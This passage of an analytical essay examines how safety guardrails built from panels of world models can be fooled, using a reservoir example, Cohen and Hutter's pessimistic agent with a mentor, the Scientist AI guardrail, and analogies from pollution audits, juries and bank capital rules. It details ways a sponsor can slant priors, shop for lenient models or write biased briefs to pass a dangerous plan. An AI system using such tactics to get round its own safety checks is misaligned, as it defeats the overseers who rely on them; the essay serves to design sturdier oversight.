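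The experiment is also an easier test of the filter than a real approval would be. The researchers drew each hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior was correct by design, and nobody had an interest in slanting it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The planning agent can also apply a worst-case rule itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its world models from highest to lowest posterior and adds them in that order until their combined posterior exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the four posteriors in the table above, β = 0.85 would keep two models and β = 0.95 would keep three. The agent is a mathematical idealisation, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for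 complicated environments.

An agent like this avoids anything unfamiliar and may never learn that a better option is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a *mentor*, a person or policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

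Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, while the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These results apply only to the long run. In a general environment, one early mistake can be irreversible, so no algorithm can guarantee a limit on its total losses.

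Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers do not have to define E in advance or even be able to recognise it. The probability that the agent causes E first is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior of the true world model. To define c, take the true model and change it so that if E ever happens, the reward is zero from then on. The prior of this doomsday model, divided by w, is c.

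The doomsday model resembles the model with the hidden crack, and the proof depends on keeping the doomsday model in the panel. It fits the data as well as the true model does until E happens. If β is high enough to keep it in the panel, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different action or defers to the mentor.

The theorem assumes that the agent's set of world models contains the true one and that its set of mentor models contains the mentor's actual policy. Real rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, so that a reward of zero occurs only in false world models. The set of world models must include the doomsday versions, so checking whether E has happened cannot take more computation than the set allows. The designers must also trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe.

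The required pessimism can be extreme. With w = 1/1,024 and c = 0.1, keeping the probability below 5% requires a β of about 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that w is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor could take all the actions for a while and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its new prior. This can raise w a great deal but cannot raise c, because the true model and its doomsday version fit the mentor's experience equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays where the designers set it.

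Keeping the reservoir higher than ever before during the flood season would be an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave that decision to the mentor, whether or not the higher level was a good idea. The mentor is also useful to a regulator because somebody has to operate the dam after the panel rejects a plan. Play on the slot machine could stop when the guardrail rejected every arm, but a river keeps flowing. The regulator could treat the existing operating rules as the mentor's policy and fall back on them.

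Later work varies this design. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies it to agents that imitate a trusted demonstrator. Ordinary Bayesian imitation rules out actions that the agent knows the demonstrator would never take, while the pessimistic version follows the stricter principle "Don't do anything I might never do". The paper also cites a result that requests for help die away quickly enough for the cubes of their probabilities to have a finite sum over all time. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent defers when its expected value falls to a trigger level, and safety concerns cause it to defer only a bounded number of times. One of the paper's central theorems still depends on the prior of the true environment. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers what to do when a capable mentor is too expensive or unavailable, and lets the agent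 do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. Any algorithm that always acts on the first round can suffer infinite expected losses.

### Moving the favourable choice into the prior

All the theories on these lists belong to one system with one prior, so whoever chooses that prior can influence which theories stay on the list. The company's engineer no longer has to insist on shape 0. He can appear more open-minded by including all three shapes, while giving shape 0.2 a prior of 13% and splitting the rest equally between the other two. The posterior of shape 0.2 is then 0.093, so at α = 0.1 it drops off the list, and the plan passes because the highest probability under the remaining shapes is 0.005. With a prior of 15%, shape 0.2 would have stayed and the plan would have failed. It is hard to see what evidence could settle whether 13% or 15% is right.

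The engineer has other options as well. The table shows three ways to remove the shape 0.2 model without falsifying any data.

| Change to the panel | Share of running total for shape 0.2 | Verdict at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None: three models with equal priors | 0.26 | fails |
| Lower the prior of shape 0.2 to 13% | 0.093 | passes |
| Add four more shape 0 models, all seven with equal priors | 0.098 | passes |
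| Split shape 0.2 into ten near-copies that share its prior | 0.033 at most for each | passes |

The third row is the most worrying for a panel of separate authors. Plain unanimity protects against recruiting lenient colleagues, and the filter removes that protection. Each additional shape 0 model adds to the running total, which shrinks the pessimistic model's share until the filter drops that model.

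The trick in the last row works because the filter is applied to each theory separately. The ten near-copies, with shapes between 0.195 and 0.205, together hold about a quarter of the posterior, but none holds enough to stay. Cohen and Hutter's version resists this trick because it limits the total posterior of the models it leaves out. At β = 0.95 it would keep nine of the ten near-copies. Adding lenient models can still defeat it, although the company would need eleven instead of four.

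None of this contradicts the theorem, which ties α to the prior of the true theory. The regulator does not know which theory is true, so she should base α on the smallest prior on the panel. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, α would have to be below 0.017 with three equal priors, 0.0065 after the engineer lowers one of them, 0.007 with seven models and 0.0017 with the near-copies. At each of these values, at least one model with a shape of about 0.2 stays on the list, so the plan does not pass.

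A filter this loose removes very little, though. If the river follows shape 0 and the filter considers only whether inflows above 2,400 occurred, the panel of three would need a record of about 330 years without one before the shape 0.2 model dropped out. With a 40-year record, the regulator cannot have both the theorem's protection and a much smaller panel. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) suggests that better proofs will not fully remove the dependence on the prior. For one standard way of mixing all computable models, an acting agent's prediction error carries a penalty of this kind in infinitely many environments.

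The theorem also assumes that the prior was set before the data arrived. An engineer who has already studied the record can write a model that gives a high probability to exactly what happened, and this will push models written without that knowledge down the ranking. Authors could register their models and priors in advance, or the regulator could score the models on data the authors have not seen, but both are difficult when the only river record is public.

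One response is to require a neutral prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, favors simpler theories, such as those with shorter descriptions. Simplicity is less neutral than it sounds. The honest engineer preferred shape 0 because it was simpler. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which a long storm causes a flood and a landslide together takes longer to describe than a model with floods alone, so it starts at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the danger. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in.

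*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of Scientist AI. It proposes training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior without acquiring goals of its own. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. The guardrail averages over theories using the whole posterior instead of relying on the most pessimistic theory.

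Their safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It measures safety relative to the posterior and does not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The argument assumes a neutral prior and a dataset that nobody has selected to cause harm. It does not cover a sponsor who engineers either one, or show whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact. LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

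### When the true theory is missing

A prior of zero is the most extreme favourable choice, since no evidence can raise it, and it makes the guarantee of the filtered list fail completely. It is often unintentional, because an author gives a prior of zero to every theory she doesn't think of.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a prior split equally between two wrong theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory in turn.

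For a regulator, filtering the panel this way can be worse than not filtering it. Suppose heads stands for harm and has a true probability of 0.5, which the two theories put at 0.6 and 0.4. Without a filter, the panel contains a sufficient model, because 0.6 is higher than the true probability. Sooner or later, the coin will have produced ten more tails than heads. The odds are then about 58 to 1 against the pessimistic theory, and the filter removes it at α = 0.05. The remaining theory puts the probability of harm at 0.4, so a plan with a true harm probability of 0.5 would pass at a threshold of 0.45.

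Filtering requires a stronger assumption than unanimity, which needs only one sufficient model. The filter's theorem protects only the true theory from removal, and a model that exaggerates the danger may be dropped because it fits the data badly. With independent data and no true theory on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit best overall. Nearly all of a river's data come from ordinary years, so the theory that fits best overall may still be badly wrong about extreme floods.

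Cohen and Hutter try to avoid the problem by allowing a very large set of models. Their main example is the set of all world models that a computer can approximate in a technical sense, which they consider large enough to make the assumption harmless. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue similarly that code and natural language can express every known scientific model. Both are reasonable claims about what is possible in principle. But in a larger set, most models must have a smaller prior. That requires a smaller α or a β closer to 1, which brings back the theories about hidden cracks.

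### Giving every author a separate list

Using separate authors can fix part of this. Each author supplies several theories and a prior over them, the filter runs once for each author, and a plan must pass under every theory left on every list. The theorem then applies if at least one author's prior for the true theory exceeds α/δ. The company's engineer can still remove shape 0.2 from his own list by giving it a prior of 13%, but it stays on the list of an author who gives the three shapes equal priors, so the plan fails.

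Merging the authors' priors first would be a mistake. Suppose one author out of ten gives the true theory a prior of 0.2 and the others have not thought of it. Averaging the ten priors gives it only 0.02, so α must be below 0.001 instead of 0.01. Merging also lets the company reduce the pessimists' weight again by adding authors. With separate lists, a new author can only add theories under which a plan must pass.

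The disadvantage is that any one author's most far-fetched surviving theory can block a plan, so separate lists will reject more plans than a single list at the same α. The regulator also has to stop authors from filling their lists with theories about hidden cracks, perhaps by asking them to defend in public any theory that blocks a plan. And if every author gives the true theory a prior of zero, the extra lists may reject more plans without making the approved ones safe.

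## How a sponsor can still get a lenient panel

Under the unanimity rule, a lenient author cannot save a plan that fails under another author's model. The electricity company therefore has to keep strict models off the panel or remove them later, which it can do without asking anyone to lie.

### Ordering ten models and submitting three

Suppose a plan for the reservoir is too dangerous, but an honest author has a 30% chance of writing a model that passes it. She might choose a mild flood curve because it is simple, or overlook landslides. If the regulator assigns three such authors and their errors are independent, the chance that all three models pass the plan is 0.3^3, or 2.7%.

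Now let the company do the hiring. It has to submit three models, and nobody asks how many it ordered. If it orders ten, it needs at least three that pass, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 − 45 × 0.3^2 × 0.7^8 = 0.617

or about 62%. All ten authors did honest work, and the regulator would find nothing wrong with the three models it receives.

A larger panel helps less than one might hope:

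| Models required | Regulator assigns the authors | Company orders 10 | Company orders 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 62% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 15% | 76% |

Each additional model the regulator requires multiplies the chance of a lenient panel under assignment by 0.3, but adds only about 3.3 to the average number of models the company has to order to get one. That average is 10 for a panel of three and 17 for a panel of five. If AI systems write the models, the extra orders may cost very little.

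Selection also makes the panel's agreement very weak evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose an honest model passes a safe plan 90% of the time. Three passes from assigned authors are 27 times as likely for a safe plan as for the dangerous one. If the company picks the best three of ten, it gets three passes almost always for a safe plan and 62% of the time for the dangerous one, so the ratio falls to 1.6. A regulator who saw all ten verdicts, with three passes and seven failures, would have overwhelming evidence against the plan.

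Assigning the authors does not fully solve the problem if the company can withdraw a rejected plan and ask for a new panel. Each new panel of three has a 2.7% chance of passing the plan, so 26 attempts give the company slightly better than even odds of approval. Companies that issue bonds can shop for credit ratings in much the same way.

### Dismissing the strict model

The company can also accept the panel and then object to one of its models. The model that blocks a plan is often the one that looks most like an outlier. If the company can strike out one of the three assigned models, the dangerous plan has to pass under only two, and its chance of approval rises from 2.7% to 21.6%. If a model from a newly assigned author replaces the one struck out, the chance is 8.4%.

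The company can exploit a statistical rule for removing outliers, even though such a rule may look fairer. Suppose the regulator drops any model whose probability of harm is more than ten times the panel's median. With flood curves of shape 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the median is 0.005 and the highest probability is 0.0125, so all three models stay and the original reservoir plan fails. The company then adds two authors who prefer shape 0. The median falls to 0.0009, and the highest probability is now about fourteen times the median. The regulator drops the shape 0.2 model, and the plan passes.

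Some models should be removed, such as one whose author confused cubic feet with cubic metres or invented a hidden crack in the dam. The regulator needs a way to remove such models that does not depend on how much they differ from the others.

### Writing the authors' brief

Model authors can disagree only about what their instructions leave open. In the reservoir example, everyone accepted a location of 1,000 and a scale of 200 for the flood curve and argued about the shape. If the company's brief instead gives the scale as 180, the yearly chance of an inflow above 2,400 under shape 0.2 falls from 0.0125 to 0.0091, and the plan passes under all three shapes. The company can easily defend 180, because an estimate of scale from 40 yearly peaks has a standard error of roughly 25.

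The company did not choose the authors here or remove anyone. It could even have hired the strictest of the three to make the panel look more credible.

Scope is harder to check than a number. A company's brief might ask for models of "natural inflows to the reservoir", which excludes the failure of another dam upstream. An author who wanted to include that failure would have to do unpaid work outside her contract, so every model built to the brief omits it. Authors can also miss the same hazard by accident, which makes a deliberate omission hard to prove.

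If the brief settles the assumption on which the verdict depends, the three authors' models will all pass the plan or all fail it. The dangerous plan then has a 30% chance of passing, the same as with one author, instead of 2.7%. The chance is higher still if the company tries several briefs in private and issues one under which the plan passes.

### Authors who want to be hired again

So far we have assumed that the authors are honest and have the same 30% chance of missing the danger whoever employs them. An author who lives on commissions from electricity companies might be more likely to pass a dangerous plan. If each of three authors has a 70% chance of passing it, the plan gets through 34% of the time, even without any selection.

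There is good experimental evidence on this kind of pressure, though it comes from pollution audits rather than world models. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays.

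The system already had safeguards, but they did not work well. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

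The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
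- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Reports just below the limit presumably attracted less attention than reports of very clean air. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

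The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them, and readings still clustered below the limit for airborne particles more than they should have. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new arrangement than under the old one. This suggests the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A regulator choosing model authors should consider who pays them at least as much as their reputation for integrity.

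Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support each other, because higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and with checks alone, an auditor who wanted the plant to hire it again would still gain from a reputation for leniency. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay had its own effect. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began.

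Model authors are hired in much the same way as these auditors, but their work is harder to check. A back-checker with the same equipment can contradict an auditor's false reading ten days later. Nobody can check a model of a once-in-a-century flood that way, and an author who chose shape 0 has not reported anything false. The regulator could ask a second author to rebuild the model from the same evidence, but a difference between the two models would not prove that either author was biased. Random assignment and central payment are easier to apply to model authors than back-checks are, because they remove the reason to please the company without requiring anyone to detect leniency.

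### Relying on the rest of the panel

Authors who are paid independently may still not work hard. Each knows that the plan must also pass under other models, and may spend less time looking for rare hazards because somebody else will probably find them.

After the attacks of September 11, when many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites, Sagan (2004) similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make a site less secure. One of his reasons is *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect colleagues to do the job.

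Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines the numbers in Sagan's illustration. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. Bunn also tries versions in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If "effectiveness" is an author's chance of noticing a fatal hazard, and one author is enough to block the plan, the chance that the panel catches the hazard is:

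| Authors | No slackening | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third author does slightly more harm than good, and a panel of six is useless. Under the mildest assumption, slackening hardly matters. Bunn notes that no public data show which assumption is closest to the truth for guards, but he finds the subtractive one implausible because many sites employ large guard forces. He also describes an opposite effect, in which guards who expect to lose any fight may run away, while a stronger force would stay. A lone author facing a powerful company might feel similarly.

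Authors who work separately cannot watch each other relax, as guards on a shift can, so they have fewer chances to learn that slacking goes unpunished. They still know that they have colleagues, but the regulator could keep the size of the panel secret. It could also adapt Bunn's suggestion of collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear sites by giving authors records from a simulated river with a known hazard and checking who finds it. Preferably, it would not tell them which river is simulated, since Bunn notes that guards always know when an attack is a drill, which makes the drills less realistic.

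Sagan had two other reasons for his warning. A larger force is more likely to include an insider who helps the attackers, and added protection may encourage people to take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses Sagan's ideas to simulate a guarded site. In the simulation, insiders could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, while extra risk-taking alone did not make adding guards backfire.

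A corrupt insider is a much smaller problem for a panel under the unanimity rule than for a guarded gate, because a corrupt model author can only withdraw her own objection. Extra risk-taking by the company is a more serious concern. If the company comes to treat the panel as its safety department, it may submit plans that its own engineers would once have rejected, and even a panel with a low miss rate will then approve a larger number of dangerous plans.

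### Fear of blame

Authors may also have reasons to be too strict. If an approved plan floods the town, an inquiry will ask whose model passed it. But nobody finds out that a blocked plan was safe, because nobody carries it out.

Suppose an author thinks a plan has probability q of being too dangerous. A miss would bring her blame M and a false alarm would bring blame F. She expects less blame from rejecting the plan whenever

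q > F/(F + M)

If an author considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she rejects any plan that she thinks has more than a 1% chance of being too dangerous. If she doesn't mind false alarms at all, she rejects a plan over any doubt. A nervous author is as free to choose shape 0.3 as the company's engineer was to choose shape 0.

Back-checks in Gujarat could show that an auditor's reading was too high as well as too low. Scoring models on years their authors have not seen can likewise catch errors in both directions for ordinary floods, but it does little to test estimates of the rare, extreme floods on which the verdict depends. Asking authors to publicly defend an assumption that blocks a plan discourages false alarms, but it also exposes strict authors to pressure from the company.

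### Withholding a warning strategically

A world model's author who only wants the right answer can still have a reason to suppress her doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A panel's approval corresponds to a jury's conviction because both require unanimity, so a miss, where the panel approves a bad plan, corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

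A vote to acquit changes the result only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror with doubts can reason that, if her vote matters, the other jurors must all have seen signs of guilt, so her doubts are probably mistaken.

For example, suppose there are three authors, a plan is as likely to be safe as not, and each author's private evidence points the right way 80% of the time. One author's evidence points to danger. Her model's verdict matters only if the other two models pass the plan, which means, if their authors are honest, that their evidence points to safety. Combined with her own evidence, this makes the odds 4 to 1 that the plan is safe. If she is willing to approve a plan that is 80% likely to be safe, she should make her model more lenient.

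The other authors can reason this way too, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the plan is safe. In equilibrium, each author with evidence of danger suppresses it just often enough that no author would gain by changing strategy. If authors will pass a plan they consider 75% likely to be safe, a panel of three has a 1.3% chance of passing a dangerous plan, and a panel of twelve has a 3.0% chance. With twelve honest authors, the chance would be practically zero. If authors have a higher standard, the problem appears only on larger panels. Authors who insist on 95% are honest on a panel of four, which passes a dangerous plan 0.16% of the time, but a panel of twelve does so 0.26% of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find more generally that requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that a larger jury can be more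 likely to convict an innocent person.

People do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had subjects make jury-like decisions in groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well.

The result also depends on how the jury works. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds the possibility of a mistrial, or limited communication between jurors, and finds conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Unanimity is then less likely to produce an error than any other voting rule. However, Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

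Neither remedy transfers easily to a panel. Authors who discuss their evidence may start to copy each other's assumptions, and then the regulator loses the independence it wanted. Declaring a mistrial and choosing a new panel gives the company another chance at a lenient one. Keeping the same panel and asking the company for more evidence would be safer.

Authors are less exposed to this problem than jurors in one respect. A juror votes on a particular defendant, but if an author has to finish her model before she sees the plan, she cannot adjust the verdict on that plan, which the verifier computes without her input. She could still make her model more lenient in general because she expects the others to be cautious, but she would know much less than a juror about when that would matter.

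### Appointment rules

The regulator can remove much of the company's influence by drawing authors at random from a pool and paying them from a central fund. The company could still cover the cost through a fee set in advance. The fee has to be high enough to pay for careful work, since an underpaid author will probably reuse an old model, much as underpaid auditors in Gujarat seem to have skipped measurements.

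Drawing the authors at random can still produce a lenient panel if most of the pool is lenient. If eight of the ten flood specialists in it prefer mild curves, a draw of three leaves out both strict specialists 47% of the time. The regulator could divide the pool by known preferences and draw from each part, or let the town downstream appoint an author of its own. It could safely let the company have an author too, because adding a model never makes a plan easier to pass. The town's author, however, gains a veto and may use it on safe plans.

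The company should also file its plan before the draw, so that it cannot adapt the plan to the authors it gets. The authors should then build their models without seeing the plan, which makes it harder for them to write in a crack that opens exactly when the operators follow the plan. But they need to know roughly what the plan involves, such as rapid changes in the water level, or they may leave out the hazards that matter most.

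Where companies may commission models themselves, registration can stop them from hiding the strict ones. A company would have to register each model when ordering it, before anyone knows the verdict, and every registered model would count. Ordering ten models would then reduce the dangerous plan's chance of passing to 0.3^10, about 6 in a million. It would also reduce a safe plan's chance from 73% to 35% if each honest model passes it 90% of the time, so companies would have a good reason not to order extra models. The register should also cover plans, so that a rejected plan resubmitted with small changes would have to pass under the models it failed before, as well as any new ones.

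Registration cannot stop a sponsor from running private tests that leave no record. If the panel's world models are written by AI systems that anyone can use, the sponsor can run the same systems privately and keep adjusting its plan until it passes. Choosing the systems at random from a varied pool makes this harder but not impossible.

Publishing the models that reject a plan lets outsiders judge whether an objection was reasonable and makes it harder to dismiss one quietly. The company can also learn from them which assumptions to plan around next time, so the regulator may prefer to wait until the case is closed to publish them.

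The regulator should have to give written grounds for removing a model, and someone who doesn't know the model's verdict on the plan should be able to check them. A mistake in units or a failure to reproduce ordinary floods would qualify, but disagreement with the other authors would not. A reviewer who hasn't seen the verdicts could apply the same tests to every model on the panel, including the lenient ones. If a model is removed, a new author from the same pool should build a replacement, and the plan should stay blocked until it is ready.

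Duflo and colleagues did not test registration, publication or grounds for removal, so the case for those rules rests on the arithmetic, not field evidence. Their experiment provides even less evidence about the brief, because the regulation already fixed the format of every audit report. Letting the regulator write the brief takes that power away from the company, but even an honest regulator can leave out the upstream dam. Authors should therefore be free to depart from the brief if they explain why, and at least one of them could receive the raw records and the safety specification with no brief at all. That author's model would take longer to build and be harder to compare with the others.

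## What banks do with challenger models and stricter-of-two capital rules

A bank that uses its own models to calculate its required capital is both sponsor and author. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require it as a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, which a bank calculates by multiplying each loan by a weight that reflects its risk. If the requirement is 8%, a €100 loan needs €4 of capital at a weight of 50%, but only €2 at a weight of 25%. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they gain from models that make their loans look safe.

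Banks check their models by building challenger models to compare them with, and managers decide what to do when the results disagree. Some capital rules require banks to calculate their capital requirement in two ways and meet the higher one. This resembles requiring a plan to pass under every world model, but one of the two calculations is a fixed public formula rather than a second independently built model.

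### How a challenger model works

A *challenger model* is a second model that a bank builds to compare with the one in use and test its results. For example, a bank's mortgage model might predict that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. A separate team builds a challenger with a different statistical method, fits it to loans from earlier years and gets 1.6% for the same borrowers. The two teams check that they define default in the same way, then compare both models' predictions with actual defaults in a year that neither team used for fitting.

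Suppose 150 borrowers defaulted that year. The model in use predicted 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if defaults are independent, so 150 would be very unlikely if that model were right. The challenger predicted 160, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 150 is well within its expected range. Defaults cluster in recessions, which makes one bad year weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, but several years of mortgage data will often show which model is more accurate.

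That doesn't work when defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has 200 loans to large companies, and its model estimates each loan's yearly chance of default at 0.05%, while the challenger estimates it at 0.1%. The probability of a year with no defaults is 90% under the bank's model and 82% under the challenger. Even ten such years would favour the bank's model by a factor of only 2.7. The bank can therefore defend the milder estimate for a long time, much as in the argument about the reservoir's flood curve.

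For fifteen years, the main US guidance on such disagreements was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter. It asked banks to investigate where a discrepancy came from and whether it was within a reasonable range. It also warned that a benchmark is only another prediction, so a gap does not prove the model wrong, and that a close match can give false comfort. After investigating, a bank might correct an error, add a safety margin, restrict the model's use, or document why it is keeping the model unchanged, but nothing in this process requires it to adopt the stricter model's result.

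On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced that letter with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists comparison with other models as one way to judge whether a model's design is sound, alongside theory and measures of interpretability. The regulators keep the older requirement of *effective challenge*, which they define as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. The experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

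Model validators have standing within a bank, but they don't have a veto. Regulators even accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before its validation is finished, as long as the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use. Under the unanimity rule, a missing result from any one model would block the plan.

The regulators also want banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, including their reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. A challenger may share these with the model it tests.

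SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. On a plain reading, this excludes a language model that writes a world model, but perhaps not the world model itself if it is an ordinary statistical program. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is one of the three regulators, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the three plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

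The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is stricter. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles that the regulator expects banks with approved internal capital models to follow. They cover identifying models, governance, development, independent validation and limiting model risk. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework, and the statement does not exclude AI. A challenger model has no automatic veto in the UK either.

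Reviews can still find a great deal when the reviewer has power over the bank. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CEPS, describes the European Central Bank's review of internal models between 2016 and 2021, which produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% on the models it covered. Banks' results still varied substantially after the review, which Arnal and Lannoo take as a reason to have a backstop as well.

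### The stricter of two calculations

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international bank capital standards, which include two ways to calculate a loan's risk weight. In the *standardised approach*, the rules fix the weight according to features such as the type of borrower, its credit rating, or the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value. In the *internal ratings-based approach*, a bank with its supervisor's permission makes its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

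The largest US banks have to calculate their capital ratios with both their internal models and the standardised approach. The Collins Amendment, a section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, prevents internal models from reducing a bank's capital requirement below the generally applicable one. The lower of the two ratios governs, so a bank has to pass under both calculations, as a plan would with two models under the unanimity rule. Once the internal figure for risk-weighted assets is below the standardised one, a bank gains nothing by making its model more lenient.

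In March 2026, US regulators proposed to replace the dual calculation with a single, largely standardised one. As Arnal and Lannoo explain, the proposal would remove internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules for the largest banks. It would keep them for market risk, the risk that price changes cause losses in a bank's trading. It was still a proposal when they wrote in June 2026, and the existing rules remained in force.

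Arnal and Lannoo argue that the proposal does not set a precedent for letting banks keep internal models without a backstop. A bank that can no longer use its own credit model to set its capital has no reason to slant that model for regulators. But its capital requirement then no longer reflects its better information about its borrowers.

They are more worried about market risk, where a bank could in some cases get permission to use the standardised figure when it is lower than the figure from its own model. If the model gave 10 and the formula gave 7, the bank would need capital for 7. Because the rule would take the smaller result instead of the larger, the second calculation could lower the bank's requirement but never raise it. Saying that two models check every plan is therefore not useful unless the regulator also explains what happens when they disagree.

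### How the output floor works

The Basel Committee's own rule for combining the two calculations is the *output floor*, which it agreed in 2017. The bank uses

max(modelled risk-weighted assets, 0.725 × standardised risk-weighted assets)

Arnal and Lannoo work through the Committee's example of a bank with modelled risk-weighted assets of 76 and standardised ones of 140. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, which is larger than 76, so the bank has to use the floor. The table shows how much capital the bank needs if the requirement is 8%. The last row applies the American principle to the same figures, although US risk weights differ from Basel's.

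| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models alone | 76 | 6.08 |
| Output floor | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Larger of the two full figures | 140 | 11.2 |

The floor applies to the bank's total. In the example, the modelled figures are 62 for credit risk, 2 for market risk and 12 for operational risk, while 72.5% of the standardised figures comes to 89.9, 2.9 and 8.7. A stricter rule could take the larger figure for each type of risk, which would give 89.9 + 2.9 + 12 = 104.8. The Committee's choice is like checking a plan under each whole model instead of combining the worst parts of each.

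The 27.5% discount leaves banks some room to bias their models towards lower capital requirements. Suppose an honestly built model would have given this bank 130. The bank could choose favourable assumptions that lower the figure to 101.5, saving about 2.3 in capital, and the floor would never bind. Lowering it further to 76 would save nothing more. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain by choosing favourable assumptions, but it does not detect or prevent the practice.

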